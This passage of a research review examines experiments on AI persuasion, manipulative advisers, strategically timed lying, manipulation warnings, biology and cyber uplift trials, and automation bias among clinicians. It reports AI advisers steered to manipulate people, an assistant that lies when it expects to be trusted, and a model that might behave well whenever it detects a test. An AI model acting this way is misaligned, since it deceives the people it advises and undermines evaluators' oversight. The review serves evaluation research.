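| Health | Asked for an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

In policy and finance, the conversations changed beliefs more than actions. Explicit steering raised the share of people who flipped on policy from 31% to about 49%, but the share who donated only from 12% to 15%. Of the twelve odds ratios for actions, four are clearly above 1. Two of these are for staking the bonus in finance, where the measure seems to count anyone who backed their final strategy, whichever fund it favoured. Some of that increase may therefore have come from people feeling more confident after discussing investing, rather than from following Gemini's advice.

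The control group read one-sided cards, so each odds ratio in the table shows roughly what a conversation with Gemini adds to one-sided reading. If the cards had been balanced, Gemini might have looked persuasive simply because it presented only one side. Comparing Gemini with one-sided cards is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a misleading brochure. An army worried about a tampered adviser needs to know the adviser's total effect, which these ratios probably understate. In health, 46% of people who started on the other side switched after reading the cards alone, so an odds ratio near 1 can still mean that Gemini changed many minds. Every group received some material, so the experiments can't show how many people would have switched anyway.

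The cards also explain much of the contrast between finance and health. After explicit steering, 49% of people strengthened their belief in finance and 59% did in health. The odds ratios relative to the cards are nevertheless 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, because the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people in finance, compared with 58% in health. By these percentages, Gemini was no less persuasive in health than in finance. For flipped beliefs, the cards were again weaker in finance, but Gemini was also more persuasive there, with 65% of people flipping compared with 55% in health.

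Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards gave analysts' views. They also suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it a duller adviser. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.1 in finance, and found it more repetitive in health. In finance, a conversation may have helped people understand technical details that the cards left unexplained. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not vary card style or safety training separately.

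Indian participants' results also differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. A developer that tested only Americans' beliefs would have missed these differences.

Unlike in the fund experiment, none of these outcomes counts as a mistake, because neither supplement was the wrong choice and a reasonable person could support or oppose each policy. The study measures how far Gemini can move people toward an assigned side, and how much harm that would cause depends on the side.

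### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues measured the AI's effect on people and also looked for manipulation in what it wrote. They had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

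Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative responses as non-explicit steering, but the outcomes on policy differed little. About 49% of people flipped their view under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering. The petition was signed by 40% and 39%, and 15% donated in both groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Explicit steering did work better in parts of the other experiments, strengthening more beliefs in finance (49% against 42%) and flipping more in health (55% against 41%). Akbulut and colleagues did not count the tactics in those conversations because they had checked the language model's judgments only on policy. The results therefore show only that the frequency of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how many people an adviser will persuade, not that the tactics are useless.

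Sabour and colleagues found something similar when they gave a third group an assistant with both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. It caused no more harmful shifts than the assistant with the aim alone. The tactics may also have made the hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial situations, 29% of people whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the aim.

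In the policy conversations, people were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

Counting tactics is also difficult. The language model used to count them agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57% of a set of harder ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of manipulative responses more than doubled, to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. A developer that relied on simulated users would have got these higher rates and would not have learned whether the tactics worked on people.

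Another kind of test measures whether a model will try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any tricks to get around its safety training. This test does not show whether the attempts would succeed, but a model that refuses to try can't persuade anyone, so its refusal rate is useful evidence as long as an attacker can't easily get around the refusals.

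Red-team exercises with professionals raise the same issue. If doctors probe a medical chatbot for wrong dosages, they learn that it can give dangerous advice, but not how many of their colleagues would prescribe those dosages. To find that out, the organisers would have to add wrong dosages to the advice that randomly chosen doctors receive about simulated patients, then count how many prescribe them. None of the experiments described here recruited deciders for their professional expertise. The only professionals were the financial advisers in the Bayreuth experiment, who gave the advice.

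### Manipulation in Google's safety policy

At least one developer now uses experiments with human participants to assess its models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that defines when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered manipulation alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Its manipulation results came from experiments with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues later described these experiments in full and added counts of manipulative tactics and detailed results by topic and country.

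In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called these experiments the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, released on April 17, still lists manipulation as a risk. Neither source shows whether the company repeated the human experiments for the Gemini models it released later in 2026. The effect depends on the model as well as on the people, so a result for Gemini 3 Pro may not hold for its successors.

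The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Explicit steering tests that danger fairly directly. It tests less directly for an aim that a model has acquired in training, because such a model would have no instructions to find and might behave well whenever it detected a test.

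### An assistant that chooses when to lie

The advisers in these experiments pushed one answer throughout a single conversation. An adviser that works with the same people for longer can be honest most of the time and mislead them only when it expects them to believe it. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested such an assistant on 25 teams of three university students who played 25 rounds of trivia.

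In each round, the players answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer and discussed it. Each player then divided points among the three players and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points its members gave to whoever was right. If all three players gave the AI 40% of their points and it was wrong, the team lost 40% of the possible score for that round.

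The AI gave the right answer 75% of the time in the first ten rounds, when it was not hostile. In the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score. It used a model of how trust rises and falls to predict how many points the players would give it, and weighed the damage a lie would do against the trust it would lose by lying. When it lied, it backed the answer of the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong in that round.

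That tactic is hard to detect with the usual measures of reliance. When the strongest player makes a mistake and the AI agrees, the rest of the team sees its two most credible members giving the same answer. The strongest player has not switched, so a switching rate based on that player's answers would record no influence. In a headquarters, a tampered system could use the same tactic by confirming an experienced analyst's mistaken view that the trucks are military.

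Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of trust, one based on psychological theory and one learned from data, and report that the AI harmed the teams with both. They measured the harm by comparing each team's scores before and after the AI turned hostile. Tiredness or harder questions could have contributed to the change. A group whose AI stayed honest for all 25 rounds would have ruled this out. Another group whose AI made the same number of errors at random times would show how much harm the AI added by choosing when to make them.

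The players did become more cautious, giving fewer points to the AI's answers as they saw it make more mistakes. Their caution limits the damage in a game where every round counts equally and players see the right answer after each one. It would protect people much less against an adviser that needed to lie only once, for instance about a missile launch, after years of accurate reports.

### Advice that did not change donations

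Some experiments have not found that AI advice changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice.

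People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they planned to donate an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. As in the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people's ratings of an adviser were a poor guide to its effect on their decisions.

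The result is consistent with the experiments with steered advisers, because Maier and colleagues did not tell ChatGPT which way to push. It mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenging them. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for human advisers. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so testing the model alone would have given the wrong idea of how it advises people.

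The charity experiment also involved a different kind of decision. Most investors in the Bayreuth experiment probably had no firm view about which fee structure was better, so a confident argument could sway them. People asked to share £97 with a charity already know roughly how generous they want to be, and their intention before the conversation strongly predicted their final decision.

The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference between ChatGPT and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, and a £10 reduction would be a third of the average donation. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Five people changed their planned donation by more than £50 after talking to an adviser, four downwards and one upwards. The experiment would be easier to compare with the other studies if ChatGPT had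 been told to argue for a large donation with some people and a small one with others.

### Warnings during the conversation

If people can't spot a steered adviser themselves, a second system might warn them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI detects manipulation. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that made ten manipulative suggestions at planned points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than the alternative.

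Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. When the dog barked and showed a message they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%. The share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%, but each group had only 30 people, so the difference is 15 people versus four.

The warnings changed decisions without making people noticeably more aware of the manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who saw the warnings flagged about as few as those who didn't. Afterwards, the two groups also rated the amount of manipulation similarly. Perhaps the interruption made people pause, or made them trust the chatbot less without knowing why. Having the dog bark at random moments for another group would help distinguish these explanations.

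Three other versions did not have a statistically significant effect. Two of them taught people about manipulation beforehand, and the third made people write a reply to each warning before continuing. People in these groups followed between 59% and 63% of the manipulative suggestions. The groups were too small to show that these versions fail, or that a warning people can dismiss works better than one they have to answer.

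*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested much more specific warnings. Its 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and the chatbot tried to steer them toward a harmful belief. About half of them saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that it could be manipulative. This group then saw labels on the manipulative replies and could click to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

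People moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The warnings also led people to see the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased, and made them less inclined to act on that advice. But Smith and colleagues did not observe any decisions. In the DeepMind experiments, beliefs often changed when actions did not, so a smaller change in belief doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement in what people do.

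No experiment has compared detailed and vague warnings on the same decision, and these two studies measured different outcomes. They therefore don't show that detailed warnings work better, even though knowing about the bank's interest did not help investors in Bayreuth.

Both studies also tested the warnings only with a manipulative chatbot, so people who distrusted everything it wrote would have appeared to do well. The dog barked about four times per person when the chatbot had no planned manipulation to detect, and these false alarms could make people doubt good suggestions too. To test for this, researchers would have to show the same warnings, including false alarms, to people with an honest adviser and count how much good advice they reject.

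Detecting the manipulation is a more basic problem. The dog's detector worked only from the conversation, and its alerts matched the planned manipulation in about 80% of messages, but the experimenters' instructions had made the manipulation fairly obvious. Smith and colleagues used a subtler chatbot and avoided the problem by having it record its tactic and hidden aim before each reply, then displaying that record in their interface. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI detector agreed with them barely more often than chance. An army that suspects its targeting system would have to rely on a detector that works from the text alone, because whoever tampered with the system would not leave a record of its aims.

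## Uplift trials: what people can do with AI help

Uplift trials study the danger that AI could give accurate help to someone who intends harm, rather than mislead its user as a steered adviser does. They compare how many people succeed at a difficult task with and without AI. Many of these trials concern biology, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The participants are volunteers who don't intend harm, and they work with safe materials or only write answers and plans.

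### Absolute and relative uplift

Suppose 4 of 100 novices complete a task using only the internet, and 10 of another 100 complete it using the internet and an AI.

absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI = 10% − 4% = 6 percentage points

relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI = 10% ÷ 4% = 2.5

On an easier task, the AI might raise the success rate from 40% to 46%. The absolute uplift would again be 6 points, but the relative uplift would be only 1.15. Absolute uplift is the better guide to how many more people will succeed. If 50 people attempted the task, 6 points would mean three extra successes in either case. A large relative uplift can mean very few extra successes if almost nobody succeeds even with the AI.

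Some trials report an odds ratio instead, which overstates the relative uplift unless success is rare.

The control group needs internet access because a real attacker would have it. If 10 in 100 people succeeded with AI, 4 in 100 with only the internet, and 1 in 100 with neither, comparing the first group with the last would give an uplift of 9 percentage points, but 3 of those points would come from material anyone can find with a search engine. Researchers also have to keep AI out of the control group, which is harder now that search engines display AI-written answers.

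### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

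Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Participants received safety training and the goal of each task, but no other instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

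The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In absolute terms, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a simple interval from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Given these intervals, the AI could have been useless or could have doubled a novice's chance of success.

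The trial was too small to distinguish between these possibilities because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% success rate they observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

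The other results suggest AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out those who dropped out weakens the protection of random assignment. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner on average, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

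After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated a relative uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is modest, but a real effect near the top of that range would be a serious concern.

AI sometimes hindered people. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

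The trial also tested specialists' forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts of success on the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose researcher was a senior author of the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results. Some reduction was reasonable, but a comparison of four successes with five is too little evidence for a large one. The trial gave better evidence about how hard the work is for novices in general, which specialists had disagreed about.

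### Biology on a computer

A study of written and computer-based work had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight benchmarks related to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between questions with AI and without it. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks that involved coding or designing experiments. Each typically did one task, either with or without AI.

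Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. Novices with AI were thus about three and a half times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

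On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts, novices with AI outscored experts who had the internet but no AI. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while the experts scored 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the fourth benchmark, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

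AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the same molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. People often failed to get the right answer from a model that could give it, or got it and didn't use it.

AI gave no advantage on one benchmark, a long task in designing virology work. The AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding and combining published information. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help.

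The headline result depends heavily on ten people who each answered many questions. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary novice. Still, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI systems, also found that AI helped non-experts. Their odds of writing a workable plan for laboratory work with viruses were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

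### Why the two trials differ

Differences in the models explain little of the gap between the two trials' results. Both trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants in the laboratory trial also received newer models, including GPT-5, before it ended.

The kind of work probably matters most. An AI can directly supply the right answer to a benchmark question, but a person in a laboratory still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something looks wrong. People often learn such skills better by watching someone, which would explain the popularity of YouTube. The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over many questions, while the laboratory participants had to succeed at all three core tasks, so failing one cancelled any advantage on the other two.

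Getting useful help from AI also takes skill. An exam question already contains the details that an expert thought relevant, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to work out what to ask. About 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret them. But better prompting may not be enough, because people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices who interacted more with the model succeeded more often in its own laboratory studies. Neither finding shows whether using AI more improves the chance of success, because people chose how much to use it.

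Giving participants more time could shrink or widen the measured benefit of AI. Participants in the computer study had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while those in the laboratory had up to 156 hours in total, long enough for someone with only a search engine to catch up. But the AI group moved through the early steps faster, and with a few more weeks it might have completed more tasks than the search-engine group.

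### Trials with newer models

Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the eight-week trial with 2026 models. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR's post proposes a new trial every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. In most of the later trials, participants only write plans.

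*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, in which 527 people with limited scientific training planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The researchers, mostly from Amazon, tested an unreleased model. Some participants planned with a search engine, some with the AI, and some planned without the AI and revised their plans with it the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

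The team decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Yet experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of conversations, depending on the type of weapon. A developer who had looked only at the quality of the instructions would have raised concerns about all four areas. The standard is strict, so the AI may still have helped in the areas that didn't meet it. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed the threshold after Amazon added safeguards.

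Trials with more highly trained people have been much smaller. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training tried to write a complete plan for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the plan fail. Nobody wrote a complete plan, but the twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six people using only the internet.

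Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model is unlikely to be less capable, so the gap probably comes from chance or small differences in conditions. For example, the earlier group could spread its work over an extra day. A company that compares two models using averages from such small groups can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

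In June 2026, Anthropic reported trials of Claude Mythos 5. Seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Five teams wrote biological attack plans, all of which had critical gaps. The company also ran an exercise in protecting rice from an engineered disease, in which six biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease expert. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the experts' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams and all of them had AI, so the exercise doesn't show how they would have ranked without it.

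The most recent trial, published in November in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compares ten novices using a new model called Beam with ten using Kimi K3, a model already available. The novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. This comparison is suited to testing whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. But the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which it can't establish without a control group that had no AI. The groups are also too small. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

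AI's effect on computer hacking looks similar to its effect on laboratory work. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to carry out simulated attacks and gave a random half of them AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. AI helped novices most at the beginning, where it may have given them the basic skills or the motivation to continue. The results may understate what a patient attacker could do with a current model, because the participants used 2025 models and half of the AI group met refusals.

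### Making dangerous errors the outcome

All these trials measure how much AI helps someone pursue a goal. The duty officer deciding whether to strike the trucks wants to avoid a terrible mistake, and we learn little about that from a trial that counts successes. An AI with no measurable uplift could still be a very harmful adviser, because the same fault can have opposite effects in the two settings. If a model gives a would-be attacker the wrong DNA sequence, the error protects the public and lowers the measured uplift, but if it tells the officer that food trucks are military, the error could lead to a strike on them.

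Errors also do less harm in an uplift trial. The laboratory participants could fail and try again, but an officer can't take back a missile. A trial about harm to well-meaning people should therefore score the first decision. Researchers should also record how sure people were, since someone who is certain has little reason to ask for a second opinion. In the computer study, people with AI who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45% accuracy, compared with roughly 35% for equally confident people without AI.

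The random assignment can stay exactly as it is. Researchers would give some officers the targeting system and others only their usual tools, show them all the same reports, and compare how often they make dangerous errors:

added harm = dangerous error rate with AI − dangerous error rate without AI

This trial would leave the system's advice unchanged, unlike an experiment with a steered adviser, so the result would include both the mistakes the advice prevents and those it causes. In the made-up result below, each group makes 1,000 decisions. The researchers also ran the system on the reports given to the officers who worked without it, to see where it would have been wrong.

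| Reports | Errors without the system | Errors with the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 920 where the system is right | 68 | 18 | −50 |
| 80 where the system is wrong | 12 | 32 | +20 |
| All 1,000 | 80 | 50 | −30 |

The added harm is −3 percentage points, so officers make fewer errors on average with the system. But where the system is wrong, it raises their error rate from 15% to 40%. If the 50 errors it prevents would each have let an enemy truck escape, and the 20 it adds are strikes on civilians, the officers kill more civilians despite making fewer errors overall. Researchers need to decide before the trial which errors count as dangerous, and then report the most serious ones separately in the results.

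The biology trials already use most of the methods needed to measure harm from AI advice. In one, Anthropic's graders counted critical failures in plans for recreating a virus. Researchers could ask laboratory safety staff to write a plan for containing a spill, with or without AI, and have graders count the mistakes that would expose someone to infection. Fewer mistakes would then mean less danger, rather than more as in the virus trial. The graders would need to be specialists and would not know who had used AI. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, several experts found the model most helpful on subjects they knew least about, and one warned that this might partly be because they couldn't recognise its errors there.

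As in experiments with planted errors, researchers could show officers extra reports that the system gets wrong, then weight the results by how often the system is wrong in practice. In the example, this gives 0.92 × 2% + 0.08 × 40%, or about 5%. Frequent mistakes would also make officers more wary, which the weighting can't correct for, and researchers still couldn't measure errors that occur once in many thousands of decisions.

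Researchers should also count errors per shift, because AI can change how many decisions people make. Suppose officers without the system review 100 reports in a shift and make 8 errors. If the system lets them review 200 with an error rate of 5%, they make 10 errors, even though each decision is less likely to be wrong.

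## Trials with professionals and in real institutions

Hospitals, courts and lenders make thousands of similar decisions and often find out later whether they were right. Their records show, for example, which patients later needed emergency care or which borrowers repaid. Researchers can therefore test how experienced professionals respond to AI advice on real cases and count their mistakes. They can't do this for nuclear crises, which are so rare that almost nobody has experience making decisions in one. Armies choose targets far more often, but they may never find out whether a truck they hit was carrying what they thought it was.

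The right answer is not always clear in civilian life either. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) point out in *Calibrated Coarsening* that radiology studies usually have to define the right answer by averaging top experts' predictions. A judge who keeps someone in jail can't observe what that person would have done if free.

### Nurses and an early-warning tool

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how AI predictions affect nurses' judgment of which patients are about to need emergency care. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and explained it for a wider audience in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who took part each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, with vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about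 each patient from 0 to 10.

The researchers gave participants no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who didn't.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages measure the change in participants' concern relative to the gap between their ratings of emergency and other patients without AI. For example, if nurses without AI gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a loss of 100% would be a shift of three points in the wrong direction, enough to give an emergency patient the rating of a non-emergency one.

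The worst results came from patients whom nurses usually found easy. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled well alone, but with its advice they adopted its mistakes. Follow-up analyses suggested that they did so because they could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, not because they were lazily handing it the decision.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The tool displayed its prediction as a solid red bar. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the bar overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. A less striking display might have done less harm, but the study did not vary the bar's design.

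Licensed nurses made up less than 3% of the sample, so the study is mainly evidence about students, although the analysis took clinical experience into account. The study included only ten patients, so the figures for the AI's best and worst predictions must rest on very few cases. Participants also rated their concern from a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward could walk over and look at the patient.

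### Testing people and AI together

Morey and colleagues call their method joint activity testing. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), it requires, at a minimum, evaluating the people and the AI together and including cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. The researchers then report the results for each kind of case separately.

A single average can hide the harm done when a tool is wrong. Suppose an early-warning tool improves nurses' performance by 60% when it is right and worsens it by 110% when it is wrong, and that it is wrong about one patient in 20. The average effect is 0.95 × 60% − 0.05 × 110%, an improvement of about 50%. The tool would have to be wrong about more than a third of patients before the average turned negative. A tool that is wrong about only one patient in 200 would have an even better average, although those patients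 might be in just as much danger.

Joint testing depends on finding the AI's weak cases beforehand. Researchers can look for these by running the algorithm on old patient records and picking out the cases it gets wrong. But Morey and colleagues accept that no test will find every failure, and warn against relying on fixing each fault as it turns up, since a fix can introduce new faults. They would rather test whether professionals can recognise and recover from a failure that nobody predicted. Their own results show how hard that is, even for nurses who had the relevant data in front of them.

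### Doctors given wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors against a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025 at several medical institutions. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* by Akhtar and colleagues (2025), all the doctors first completed a course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Reviewers scored the diagnoses without knowing which advice each doctor had seen.

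Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice without deliberate errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports average diagnostic accuracy of 84.9% in the group without planted errors and 73.3% in the group with them. It gives the reduction as 14 percentage points, presumably after a statistical adjustment, since the raw gap is 11.6. Accuracy on the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower in the group with planted errors.

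These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors scored about 62% on the other three, some 23 points below the control group. As in the nurse study, the overall figure understates the effect of the AI's wrong advice.

Trained doctors who were free to reject the AI's advice still did worse when it contained mistakes. The gap between the groups reflects both harm from the errors and the loss of the help that the control group received. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have been better off that way. Every doctor took the training, so the trial also doesn't show whether it helped.

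*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a follow-up trial that tests a way of reducing this effect in 72 randomly assigned doctors with AI training. One group sees the model's usual accuracy and a confidence signal for each case. Like the warnings about manipulative chatbots, this signal could make doctors doubt good advice as well as bad. It also works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

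Experience helps more than the Pakistani trial might suggest, but not enough to make people safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

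| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the AI's wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread most of the mammograms where it was wrong. The study let people build up trust before the errors began, which few experiments do, but ten correct suggestions are very different from years of them. The AI was then wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Because the study compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions, some of the difference could arise because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, or because the radiologists lost the benefit of good advice.

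An experiment with 223 healthcare professionals compared wrong AI advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided, while correct advice made them ten times more likely to decide correctly. A tenfold rise in probability is possible only if unaided accuracy was 10% or less, so the figure is probably an odds ratio. The drop in accuracy supports the interpretation that wrong advice does harm beyond failing to help.

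### Trials that found little effect or a benefit

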